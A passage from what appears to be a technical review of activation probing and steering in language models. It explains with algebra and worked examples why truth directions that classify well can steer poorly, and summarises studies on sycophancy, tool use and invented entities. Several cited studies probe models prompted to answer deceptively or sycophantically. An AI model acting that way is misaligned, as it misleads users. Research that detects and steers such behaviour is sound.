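The team reports no random directions for comparison, so it's unclear how unusual a change of 0.05 or 0.07 is. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) provides a more demanding model for such tests. It steered models towards various behaviours with contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference in means, and found an average gain of 0.124 on its own measure. It compared the learned vectors with three kinds of control:

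- random vectors of the same length
- vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels
- vectors that changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount

All three had average effects near zero. Shuffling the labels would be especially informative for Stratified INLP, because it would show what the whole procedure of fitting and removing directions produces when the labels are unrelated to truth. Matching the disturbance on unrelated prompts would help rule out a general change in confidence.

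The team's method for finding the direction may also have weakened the steering. They compared logistic regression, difference-in-means and a related classifier, and chose logistic regression because it transferred best between the truth types. That is a sensible way to choose a probe, but earlier studies often found that classifier weights steer more weakly than a difference in means. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiments, the best classifiers had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 and the difference in means only 0.60 to 0.89, yet the strongest steering directions lay closer to the difference in means.

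This can't fully explain why the general direction did worse than the specialised ones, because all of them came from logistic regression. But logistic regression could still hurt the general direction more. A classifier that has to work in 14 domains must avoid interference from more unrelated features, which may tilt it further from the difference in means. Running the same procedure with difference-in-means directions would test this.

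The choice of layer could also favour one kind of direction. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements continues to emerge through the late layers, unlike factual truth. The team steered only at layer 15 of 32, which may suit factual directions better than one that must also cover logic.

### A dispute about sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) disputes the idea that sycophancy and factual falsehood are largely separate. Pandey argues that transfer between them was poor because trained probes pick up variation specific to one task, whereas a difference in means captures what the tasks share. Pandey's sycophancy probes scored 0.83 to 0.85 on factual falsehoods in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. However, those probes were also trained, using logistic regression, so their success doesn't show that training the probes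 caused the earlier poor transfer.

A better explanation is that the two studies define sycophancy differently. Pandey compares prompts where the user states a wrong answer with prompts where the user states a right one, and reads the activations before the model replies. A probe can succeed there by detecting whether the user's claim is true, so it should transfer well to factual statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares replies where the model gave up its earlier answer with replies where it didn't.

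Pandey also tested for causal effects across the two tasks by removing difference-in-means directions. In Mistral-7B, removing the direction for factual falsehood reduced sycophancy by 14 per cent, but removing the sycophancy direction increased the corresponding measure for lying by 11 per cent. After Pandey trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to be less sycophantic, removing either task's direction reduced the measure for the other task, by 18 and 22 per cent in Mistral and by 54 and 42 per cent in Gemma. These directions therefore seem to have some causal effect beyond their original task, but how much depends on the model and on which task supplied the direction.

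### A general direction needs more than one test

The steering experiment compares 14 specialised directions with a single general one. Stratified INLP produces several general directions at right angles to one another, and in the 70B model at least the first five classified well across domains. If steering with the other general directions also made the 8B model worse at preferring correct answers, generality itself would be a more plausible cause of the decline. If some of them helped, the −0.07 result would only show that the most accurate general classifier was a poor choice for steering.

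The test also favours the specialised directions. SimpleQA consists of factual questions, and if each of the 14 specialised directions came from a different dataset, eight came from the factual datasets of earlier studies. A general direction should be most useful when the test domain is unlike any single training set. To find out which direction steers best across domains, the team would also have to apply all 15 to fiction, ethics, logic and sycophancy, leaving the test domain out of training each time. The general direction could have the best average even if a different specialised direction worked better in each domain.

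In the 70B model, the specialised directions classified statements outside their own domains at close to chance. If the same is true in the 8B model, most of them changed its preferences on SimpleQA without being able to tell true answers from false ones there. But SimpleQA resembles several of the training sets, so some of these directions may classify its answers quite well. The study gives no figures for this, though the 1,024 pairs of right answers and distractors would be enough to measure it. High AUROCs would mean that the directions are less specialised than they look, and that those that steer the model on SimpleQA can also classify its answers. AUROCs near 0.5 would make it more likely that steering changed the model's confidence without changing its judgment of what is true.

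## Why can a direction that reads truth well fail to change it?

A direction can classify statements as true or false accurately and still fail to change the model's truth judgments. Its accuracy depends on where the activations of true and false statements lie, but its effect on judgments depends on what the later layers compute from those activations. Simple algebra shows how much success at the two tasks can differ, and what would have to hold for accurate classification to guarantee a change in judgments.

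### What reading and writing depend on

Suppose a researcher finds a direction w in domain A and uses it in domain B. Let d_B be the average activation of true statements in B minus that of false ones. Let Σ_B be the within-class covariance, a table of how much each entry of the activation varies among statements with the same truth value, and how the entries vary together. Along w, the class averages lie w·d_B apart, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣ_B w. If those scores follow a normal distribution,

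AUROC in B = Φ( w·d_B / √(2wᵀΣ_B w) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Writing depends on the downstream sensitivity, g_B, which lists how much the model's verdict, P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), changes per small step in each entry of the activation. Adding a small vector v changes the verdict by about g_B·v. In a linear model, whose verdict is a weighted sum of the entries, this is exact, and the normal gap between true and false statements is g_B·d_B. The normalised indirect effect is then

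NIE in B = (g_B·v) / (g_B·d_B)

Under Marks and Tegmark's rule for the dose, v = (w·d_A / w·w) w.

The sensitivity g_B doesn't appear in the formula for the AUROC. The earlier layers determine d_B and Σ_B, while the later layers determine g_B. Training favors later layers that use what the earlier ones compute, but the part they use may differ from the part w picks out.

### A good classifier that barely moves the verdict

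In an invented example, each activation has only two entries. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so d = (2, 0). Within each class, both entries have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The second entry has the same average for true and false statements, so by itself it carries no information about truth. But it shares most of its noise with the first entry, so subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first removes much of that noise.

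The best linear classifier is therefore w = (1, −0.8). Its average scores for the two classes differ by 2, its scores have variance 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, and its AUROC is Φ(2/√0.72), or 0.99. The difference in means uses only the first entry, which has variance 1, so its AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

Now suppose the later layers have sensitivity g = (0.6, 0.8). The normal gap is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The dose rule turns the classifier into the vector (1.22, −0.98), which changes the verdict by 0.6 × 1.22 − 0.8 × 0.98 = −0.05. Its NIE is about −0.04, so the better classifier has almost no effect on the verdict, and that small effect is in the wrong direction. Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), changes the verdict by 1.2, which is an NIE of 1.

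The classifier fails to change the model's judgment because it has a negative weight on the second entry. Subtracting that entry cancels noise when the direction is used to read truth, but pushing the model along the same direction lowers the entry, which reduces its contribution to a TRUE judgment in the later layers.

The later layers in this example also classify statements poorly. They score them by g·x, which has an AUROC of only 0.74. If they weighted the entries of x as the best classifier does, both directions would have an NIE of 1. So this kind of failure requires a model whose truth judgments are less accurate than a probe on its activations could be. LLaMA-7B is such a model, since Li and colleagues' probes were far more accurate than its answers.

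Sadeghi and Becker studied the directions between these two extremes. Their family is

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d, scaled to length 1

where I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to 0 gives the best classifier, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. In the invented example, the family looks like this:

| λ | Direction | AUROC | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.99 | −0.04 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.98 | 0.40 |
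| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 1.00 |

A direction that reads truth slightly less accurately can steer the model much better. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiments, on truthfulness and sentiment in three models, reading worked best when λ was close to the average variance of an entry, and steering worked best at 10 to 316 times that value. In a sweep over layers, the best steering direction was either the same as the best reading direction or closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

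### Why the classifier tilts

Marks and Tegmark proved that this tilt is what we should expect from logistic regression. If true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ and opposite averages θ and −θ, then with unlimited data logistic regression finds a direction proportional to

Σ⁻¹θ

The proof rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction. In the rescaled space, the best classifier points from one average to the other. Translating it back to the original space introduces the factor Σ⁻¹. In the example, Σ⁻¹(1, 0) is proportional to (1, −0.8).

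Real probes match the theorem only roughly. Activations have thousands of entries, often more than there are training statements, so many different directions can separate the training data. When Tiwari and colleagues varied the penalty that logistic regression places on large weights, training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent, but the probe relied on different features. They compared each probe's 30 most heavily weighted features with those of a probe without a penalty. At the strongest penalty, only 7 per cent of all the features on the two lists appeared on both. High accuracy therefore doesn't determine the direction, and different directions could have very different effects on the verdict.

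The same tilt appears in earlier brain research. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish filters, which extract a signal from a recording, from patterns, which show where the signal appears in it. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second sensor from the first, giving them weights of equal size, although the second contains no brain signal. A brain–computer interface needs the filter, but a surgeon who used it to locate the signal could remove the wrong tissue.

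A linear probe is a filter, and the difference in means is a pattern. For a single signal, Haufe and colleagues convert a filter w into its pattern a with

a ∝ Σ_x w

where Σ_x is the covariance of all the activations, true and false together. In the invented example, Σ_x has variances 2 and 1 and covariance 0.8, so the classifier (1, −0.8) becomes (1.36, 0), which points along the difference in means. Filter and pattern coincide if, for example, the entries are uncorrelated and vary equally. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses the same distinction to specify concepts in an image task, and found that results improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern.

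But a pattern shows only how activations change with truth. It doesn't show how the later layers respond, so it can't replace g.

Logistic regression and difference in means sometimes give nearly the same direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two methods' directions for honesty had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model. Even 0.80 doesn't guarantee similar steering, because the two directions in the invented example have a similarity of 0.78. A push along w is certain to go the right way only if the angle between w and d and the angle between g and d add up to less than 90 degrees. In the example, they are 39 and 53 degrees, which add up to 92.

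### Why the units matter

If we multiply the second entry of the invented activation by 10 and divide the later layers' weight on it by 10, the model computes the same verdicts as before. The best classifier becomes (1, −0.08), which scores every statement as before and so has the same AUROC. But its NIE rises from −0.04 to 0.98, because the push now hardly changes the second entry. The difference in means has an NIE of 1 in both cases.

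A direction can read truth well but fail to change it because a probe's weights score activations, while a steering vector shifts them. If the activations are expressed in different units, the weights and the steering vector rescale inversely. A researcher who adds a probe's weights to an activation is therefore using a scoring rule as if it were a shift. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more broadly that "linear representation" covers a family of claims, and that researchers often change their assumptions without saying so when they move from finding a direction to intervening with it.

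Sadeghi and Becker use one method to transfer scoring rules (probes) between models and another to transfer displacements (differences in means). Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC. Transferred differences in means kept 44 to 93 per cent of the receiving model's steering effect, and did worse than the matching probe in 11 of 12 cases.

### The difference in means always succeeds in its own domain

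In a linear model, adding d to a false statement's activation changes the verdict by g·d, which is also the normal gap between the verdicts on true and false statements. The NIE is therefore 1 for any g, as long as the model's verdicts differ between the two groups.

This holds even for a direction that has little to do with truth. If all the true statements were about cities and all the false ones about animals, the difference in means would consist largely of topic, but it would still have an NIE of 1 on those statements. In a real model the NIE can miss 1 because the verdict isn't linear, or because some of the difference between true and false statements reaches the verdict through activations that the researcher left alone. Those are facts about the model and the place of the intervention, not about whether the direction represents truth. In another domain, the NIE of the difference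 in means is

(g_B·d_A) / (g_B·d_B)

which can take any value. Only tests in other domains can therefore show whether the direction has a general effect.

Nora Belrose gave a more general argument for the difference in means in a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Suppose the model relies on some unknown linear score β·x, perhaps for a concept that only roughly matches the researcher's idea of truth. Belrose assumes only that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. The score is then higher on average for statements labelled true than for those labelled false, which means β·d > 0, so adding d always raises the score. For any direction that doesn't point along d, some score that meets the assumption would fall. The best classifier in the example doesn't point along d, and adding its direction lowers g, which meets the assumption.

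The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. For a push of fixed length, the effect can be arbitrarily small. The guarantee also applies to domain B only if the score that the model uses there would predict the labels in domain A, where the researcher computed d. A high AUROC in B does not ensure this.

### A shared direction that writes in neither domain

For a second example, take an activation with three entries. The first differs between true and false statements in both domains, the second only in domain A, and the third only in domain B:

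d_A = (1, 1, 0)  d_B = (1, 0, 1)

Suppose the later layers don't use the shared entry, so g = (0, 1, 1). To calculate AUROCs, let each entry also have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column gives the results for a sensitivity of (0, 0, 1) in domain B instead.

| Direction | AUROC in A | AUROC in B | NIE in B, g = (0, 1, 1) | NIE in B, g = (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
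| Shared entry (1, 0, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| A-only entry (0, 1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference in means from A (1, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference in means from B (1, 0, 1) | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |

The shared direction classifies statements equally well in both domains, but moving activations along it doesn't change the model's verdict in either. In domain B, the A-only direction can't classify statements, yet moving along it shifts the verdict by the whole normal gap. The difference in means from A classifies statements in B and also shifts the verdict there by the whole gap. Its shared entry accounts for all of the classification, and its A-only entry accounts for all of the shift. If the sensitivity in B were (0, 0, 1) instead, the difference in means would have no effect on the verdict there, but all the AUROCs would stay the same, so no amount of classification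 data could distinguish the two models.

Training one probe on both domains wouldn't necessarily isolate the shared entry. With equal noise in every entry, the pooled difference in means and the pooled classifier both point along (1, 0.5, 0.5), which writes fully in both domains. But if the noise in the shared entry has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the correction by Σ⁻¹ turns the classifier to about (1, 0.02, 0.02), and its NIE falls to 0.04. The difference in means doesn't change. This is one way logistic regression could have weakened the general direction in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Unlike the study's superposition explanation, this one treats the shared direction as a separate entry.

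### Measuring and intervening at the last layer

At a model's last layer, the relation between reading and writing is known exactly. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from how a model computes the probability of each possible next word:

P(word) ∝ exp( λ·γ(word) )

Here λ is the final activation, and γ(word) is a fixed vector for that word. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). The difference between the two word vectors therefore reads the concept of male versus female from the activation, a role Park and colleagues call "measurement".

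Their intervention representation is a vector that, when added to λ, raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of any independent choice, such as "King" over "king". It must have a positive product with the measurement vector for its own concept and a product of zero with those for independent concepts. The measurement vector γ̄ usually fails the second requirement. Park and colleagues convert it into an estimated intervention vector with

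λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-7B, adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most probable next word, and stronger pushes drove "king" out of the top five.

The link Park and colleagues establish between measuring a concept and changing it doesn't quite apply to truth probes. At the last layer, the vector that measures the model's choice between "king" and "queen" also determines how that choice responds to changes in the layer's activations. Adding this vector would raise the odds of "queen", but it could also change unrelated choices. A truth probe in a middle layer has no such built-in connection to the output, because its weights come from labelled examples and many layers of computation separate it from the model's truth judgment. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future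 work, and truth isn't among the 27 concepts they test.

### Reading after the model has finished

Each layer adds to the residual stream and doesn't have to erase what is already there. Information about whether a statement is true can therefore stay readable at the statement's full stop long after the model has used it. The model gives its verdict at a later position, which can get information from the full stop only through attention. Once the last layer's attention has run, no change at the full stop can affect the verdict, so g is exactly zero there, even though a probe may still have an AUROC near 1.

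The best layer for reading a direction can come later than the best layer for steering with it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) proposes that steering needs a layer where the information is already clear enough and enough layers remain to act on it. In three multimodal models, the best reading layer was between 29 and 100 per cent of the way through the network, while the best steering layer was between 48 and 74 per cent. These two requirements didn't explain every result, and the study suggests that some models also have a minimum depth for effective steering.

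Adding a vector to a model's activations can steer its answer many layers before that answer can be read from them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, the vector for this task worked best around layer 5, but the answer became readable only at layer 30. The study read answers by converting intermediate activations directly into words, so a trained probe might have found them sooner. The vector probably starts a process that takes many layers to produce the answer.

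Later layers can also undo the effect of steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering along a probe's weights at one layer changed the probe's readings there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When steering covered a range of layers, the effect reached the output. Marks and Tegmark intervened on seven layers of the 13B model, so a test of the same direction at a single layer might have found a much weaker effect.

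### When the sensitivity changes

Both worked examples treat g as fixed within a domain, but in a real model g depends on the whole activation and the rest of the prompt. Attention may rely on the full stop in one prompt and on the statement's last word in another. A direction can then classify statements equally well in both prompts but affect the verdict in only one.

A large push can also move the activation to a region where g is different. The verdict P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) can't exceed 1, so its response to larger pushes must eventually flatten. Llama models also rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. If a researcher adds a vector as long as the activation and at right angles to it, this rescaling shrinks the original contents to 71 per cent of their size. The push then weakens everything else the layer takes in, including information unrelated to truth.

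### When would general reading guarantee general writing?

Classifier generality requires w·d_B to be positive and large compared with the spread of scores in every domain. Causal generality requires g_B·w to have the same sign as g_B·d_B in every domain, and to be large enough to matter. If the model distinguishes true from false in each domain and the push is small enough for the linear approximation, any of these conditions would take us from reading to writing:

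- **The later layers use w itself.** If g_B is a positive multiple of w in every domain, the NIE in B is (w·d_A)/(w·d_B). It equals 1 when true and false statements lie equally far apart along w in both domains, and 0.5 when they lie twice as far apart in B.
- **True and false differ along the same line everywhere.** If d_B = k·d_A with k above zero, the difference in means from A has an NIE of 1/k in B, whatever the sensitivity there. Researchers can check this condition from activations alone by comparing the differences in means across domains. A high AUROC is not enough, because it requires only that w has a large enough product with d_B.
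- **The model judges as well as the best probe.** Suppose w is the best linear classifier in every domain, with normally distributed classes of equal covariance, and the model's verdicts separate true from false equally well. If activations vary in every direction, only one direction achieves that separation, so g_B must be a positive multiple of w. Real activations don't meet that requirement, because they hardly vary along most directions.

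There is little evidence that any of these conditions holds generally for truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false statements often align across datasets, but not always. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned in later layers. The condition on differences in means may therefore hold for some domains in some layers.

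### What has been measured for truth

Tiwari and colleagues came closest to comparing w with g directly. They used Bürger and colleagues' truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, at the last token of prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how well each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the choice between True and False responded to it. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, and their rank correlation was 0.10.

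Removing the whole probe direction still changed 18.1 per cent of answers, and removing just 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 12.1 per cent, so partial overlap between w and g is evidently enough for some effect. The share of answers changed by removing these 16 features ranged from zero in two of the twelve sets of statements to 24 per cent for translations. This variation could reflect differences in sensitivity or in how active the features were, and each set had only 70 statements. Calculating g_B·w separately for each domain would be a direct test.

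The best-supported explanation is that the classifier tilts away from the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this tilt improves reading and how much it weakens steering on TruthfulQA. The tilt could also explain why logistic regression changed LLaMA-2-13B's truth judgments so much less than the difference in means did, but nobody has measured g in that model to check.

Later layers might ignore a shared truth direction, but this hasn't been established. The general direction in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did change the model's preferences, though the wrong way, and the study didn't measure sensitivity. A better candidate is the direction in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that read a secret bit perfectly but had no effect at small steering strengths. Steering with the opposite sign also failed on the trials where that sign should have produced truthful answers,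 although the test could have missed a weak effect.

Nobody has shown that a truth direction stops changing the model's truth judgments because the model has already used the information. Bajwa and Poesio found gaps between the layers where truth is best read and those where steering works best, but these gaps don't settle the question because the vectors at those layers also differ.

Steering had the opposite effect after the conversation about chakras, which is direct evidence that context changes the effect of a direction. The sign of g·w must have changed, at least on average over the push.

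Marks and Tegmark's results also show that the linear approximation is inaccurate for truth. In a linear model, adding a vector to false statements and subtracting it from true ones would give equal NIEs, but on LLaMA-2-70B they differed widely. Some of the difference may come from measuring probabilities. Repeating the comparison with log-odds would show how much comes from the layers between the intervention and the output.

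## Does the same gap appear for concepts other than truth?

The same gap appears for several other concepts, whose directions classify accurately but steer badly. It doesn't appear for every concept, since a direction chosen for how well it separates English from Chinese can switch the language a model writes in. Most of the evidence comes from small, single-team preprints from 2026, often covering one or two models, so the individual results need replication.

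Sadeghi and Becker ran similar tests on three concepts in the same three models. For sentiment, learned from Yelp reviews, the best classifier had 99 to 111 per cent of the steering effect of the difference in means, compared with 21 to 64 per cent for truthfulness. The third concept, "unknown", separates questions that a model never answered correctly in six tries from the rest. Steering towards it made the models abstain on questions where they had been giving uncertain wrong answers. In LLaMA, the difference in means raised abstentions on these questions by 44 percentage points and the best classifier by 32. In Qwen and Gemma, the effects of the two directions were within two points of each other. The three tests measure different behaviours, so the comparison is rough, but replacing the difference in means with the best classifier seems to weaken steering most for truthfulness.

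### A perfect classifier of tool use

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, instructed models to start every step of a solution with a marker and a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code". They recorded the activation at the marker, just before the heading word, and subtracted the Code average from the Reasoning average. Adding the resulting vector should make the model reason instead of running code.

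In Llama-3.1-70B, they compared it with four other directions at layer 45, all scaled to the same length, on 200 new maths questions.

| Direction | AUROC | Tool calls per question | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.945 | 0.235 | 69.5 |
| Difference-in-means, corrected for each entry's variance | 0.961 | 0.405 | 69.0 |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 69.5 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 | 74.0 |
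| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 | 73.5 |

In the first three rows, the better classifiers steer worse, as the geometric explanation predicts. Compared with the random vector, the probe still removed about 0.4 tool calls per question, while the difference in means removed about 1.4.

The comparison has no unsteered figure, so it is unclear how much the random vector alone reduced tool use. The study's main results give 3.53 calls per question for this model on maths without steering, but that figure may not apply here. The main results also give 0.82 calls with the difference in means, compared with 0.235 in this comparison, probably because the questions or prompts differ.

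Chen and colleagues also checked whether the vector merely suppresses the word "Code". In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed 70 per cent of tool calls when the heading was "Action_B", compared with 95 per cent for the original heading. It removed 64 per cent when the model wrote its steps in JSON, a structured data format with no headings. A vector fitted on JSON steps removed only 15 per cent of the calls under the heading format. Even a change of format can therefore weaken steering, by very different amounts depending on which format the vector was fitted on.

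### Invented entities

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. The model made up answers to about 70 per cent of the first group. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the groups with an AUROC of 1.000. Odd-looking names may explain part of this, since the length of the name's input vector alone gave 83 per cent accuracy. But one attention head also separated obscure real entities from famous ones, so the model seems to represent how familiar an entity is.

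The difference in means also separated the groups perfectly, but adding it reduced refusals. In a linear model, adding it would have increased refusals, because Gemma normally refuses some questions about invented entities and almost none about real ones. The main text gives no refusal rate for this test, so the result is hard to assess.

Galeone and colleagues built two more directions from output vectors, the fixed vectors a model uses to score each possible next word. Their detection direction points from confident openings such as "The" to cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". Their refusal direction points from words such as "Yes" to words such as "cannot". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, compared with a typical magnitude of about 0.02 for unrelated directions. This figure depends on the choice of words. For example, "It" counts as cautious in the detection direction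 but compliant in the refusal direction.

The paper's title overstates the failure, because the direction that failed was the one fitted on activations. The detection direction built from output vectors also classified the questions almost perfectly, and adding it cut made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent without causing any refusals of real questions. In a sweep on 20 invented entities, adding this direction raised refusals from 60 to 85 per cent, while adding the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it raised them to 80 per cent.

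### Output format, and why the cosine doesn't predict control

The same team found a direction that both classified Gemma's output format and changed it. When asked for JSON, Gemma always wrapped its answer in code fences (the rows of backticks that mark a block of code). The format direction is the output vector for an opening brace minus the output vector for a fence. It separated fenced from unfenced answers, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed every fence while leaving all the answers correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect. This result is unsurprising, because the vector encodes the choice between a brace and a fence and acts on that same choice in the last layers.

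Galeone and colleagues concluded that the cosine between a detection direction and a steering direction does not predict which behaviours a detector can control. For format, a direction fitted on activations was also nearly at right angles to the direction that removed the fences, although format is easy to steer. The cosine between the two detection directions for invented entities was only 0.11, so no single angle describes the relation between detection and steering.

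They propose checking whether a direction that steers a behaviour also classifies. The format direction classifies almost perfectly, but the refusal direction separates invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule, and the check requires already having a direction that steers.

### Risky bets

People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a realised one. *Representation Without Control* tested whether a direction for this distinction controls Gemma 3 4B's bets. The direction was a difference in means at layer 18, fitted on 756 pairs of prompts. It ranked the realised prompt above the paper one in 91 per cent of validation pairs and 81 per cent of the casino and finance pairs later used for steering. In a small set written by another model, it did so in 93 per cent of 28 pairs and 75 per cent of 12.

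The model then chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. At all five steering strengths, the median change in both was zero. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the model was steered towards "realised" or "paper". Steering slightly changed how the model labelled the situation. It chose "realised" 14.0 per cent of the time without steering, 19.8 per cent when steered towards "realised" and 12.0 per cent when steered towards "paper".

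The pushes were probably large enough. Realised and paper prompts in the steering set lay 137 units apart along the direction, and the largest push was 150, if both figures use a direction of length 1. But the team intervened at only one layer and one token position. More fundamentally, the model may not normally use this distinction when it bets. Within matched pairs, the difference along the direction barely correlated with the difference in wagers (0.07). If realised and paper losses lead to the same bets, pushing along even a perfect direction for the distinction should leave the bets unchanged.

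### Medical mistakes

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. Liu calls the wrong attempts on these questions "overthinking". A probe distinguished them from other wrong answers with 71.6 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the more common kind would be right 66.7 per cent of the time, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.672. A probe that separated overthinking from correct answers did better, at 81.5 per cent.

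Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, varying the direction, layer and strength, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering with the better probe added 1.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. The method can change a model's behaviour, since it steered refusals and three of the 29 versions changed 38 to 56 per cent of the answers. Removing the overthinking direction cut accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. The later layers therefore respond to the overthinking direction, and Liu suggests that it overlaps with what the model needs for correct reasoning.

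A fixed vector also pushes every question the same way, although each needs a different correction. A small neural network that adjusted its edit to each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 right ones wrong. The medical probe also transferred to science questions better than steering did. Its balanced accuracy on them was 61.4 per cent (chance is 50), while targeted steering at one layer changed accuracy by 0.0 points on 300 questions.

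### Where to read and steer emotion

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* measured how well emotion could be read and steered at each layer of omni-modal models, which take in text, sound and images. A separate classifier rated the text the models wrote.

| Model | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
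| MiniCPM-o | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In Qwen, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the joy rating by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. The paper's headline 26-fold gap compares these two figures, so it reflects both which layers were steered and how many. Steering at just one earlier layer raised the rating by 0.15 (with a 95 per cent interval that just includes zero), about seven times the effect at layer 27.

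The correlations are positive, so a layer's reading accuracy weakly predicts how well steering works there. Because the team fitted a new direction at each layer, the results are about which layer to intervene on. They don't show that the same vector can read a concept well and steer the model badly.

### A direction that switches languages

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a case where a direction that separated two languages could also steer the model. For each layer, Srivastav computed the 150 directions along which activations for United Nations sentences varied most, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The steering test used sentences from a different collection.

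In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the English-to-Chinese direction at layer 18 produced answers that were 99.4 per cent Chinese characters, compared with 2.7 per cent for random vectors of the same length. The English-to-Spanish direction also worked, so the effect doesn't depend on a change of script. Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results, though adding random vectors in late layers also changed its output language somewhat.

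The control has limits. The push at layer 18 was five times the average distance between the languages. Switching to Chinese was harder at layer 12, and pushes at the last layer often led to repetition. Ablation at the last layer cut the Chinese share of Qwen's output from 89 to 18 per cent but didn't eliminate it, so one direction didn't carry all the information about language.

The way Srivastav chose the direction may have helped, because it excludes directions along which activations hardly vary.

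### Does closeness to the output tokens explain the differences?

The easiest behaviours to steer seem to be those that depend on a simple choice of words:

| Concept | What steering has to change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | The opening token | Full control |
| Output language | The language of each word | Nearly full control at some layers |
| Tool use | The next heading | Strong with the difference in means, weak with the probe |
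| Invented entities | The opening of a refusal | Partial control with output vectors, wrong way with the difference in means |
| Emotion | The tone of the wording | Strong in two of three models |
| Realised gains | A wager and a risk level | No reliable control |
| Medical mistakes | The answer after long reasoning | No reliable improvement |

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this idea with the logit lens. The lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's activation to see which word it would predict. Across 24 pairs of alternatives in five models, the lens's best accuracy predicted how far steering could raise the probability of a target word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The accuracy of a trained probe did not predict this. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe was over 93 per cent accurate at every layer, but steering in early layers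 had no effect.

Part of the correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but at least 0.84 in the larger ones. The test also favours the hypothesis, because it counts only changes in the probability of a single next word. When Billa compared tasks that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation fell to 0.18. The seven concepts in the table differ even more, so Billa's result can't explain the contrasts between them.

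Steering can also work before the relevant word is readable, as it did with function vectors. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards an emotion worked best around layers 17 to 20, but the logit lens ranked the emotion's name around ten-thousandth until layer 23. *Steerable but Not Decodable* looked for hidden answers at the layers where its function vectors worked. Correcting the lens for each layer failed to reveal them in 93 per cent of cases, while a small neural network found them in five of ten cases. Steering therefore doesn't seem to require closeness to the output.

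Tool use shows that closeness isn't sufficient either. The probe read the activation immediately before the heading, as close as possible to the choice of word, but still steered much less than the difference in means. Closeness may help predict whether any fixed vector can control a behaviour, but the method for finding the vector also matters. If closeness does help, a TRUE or FALSE verdict should be easier to steer than a written answer.

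## When steering works, does it show that the model uses the direction?

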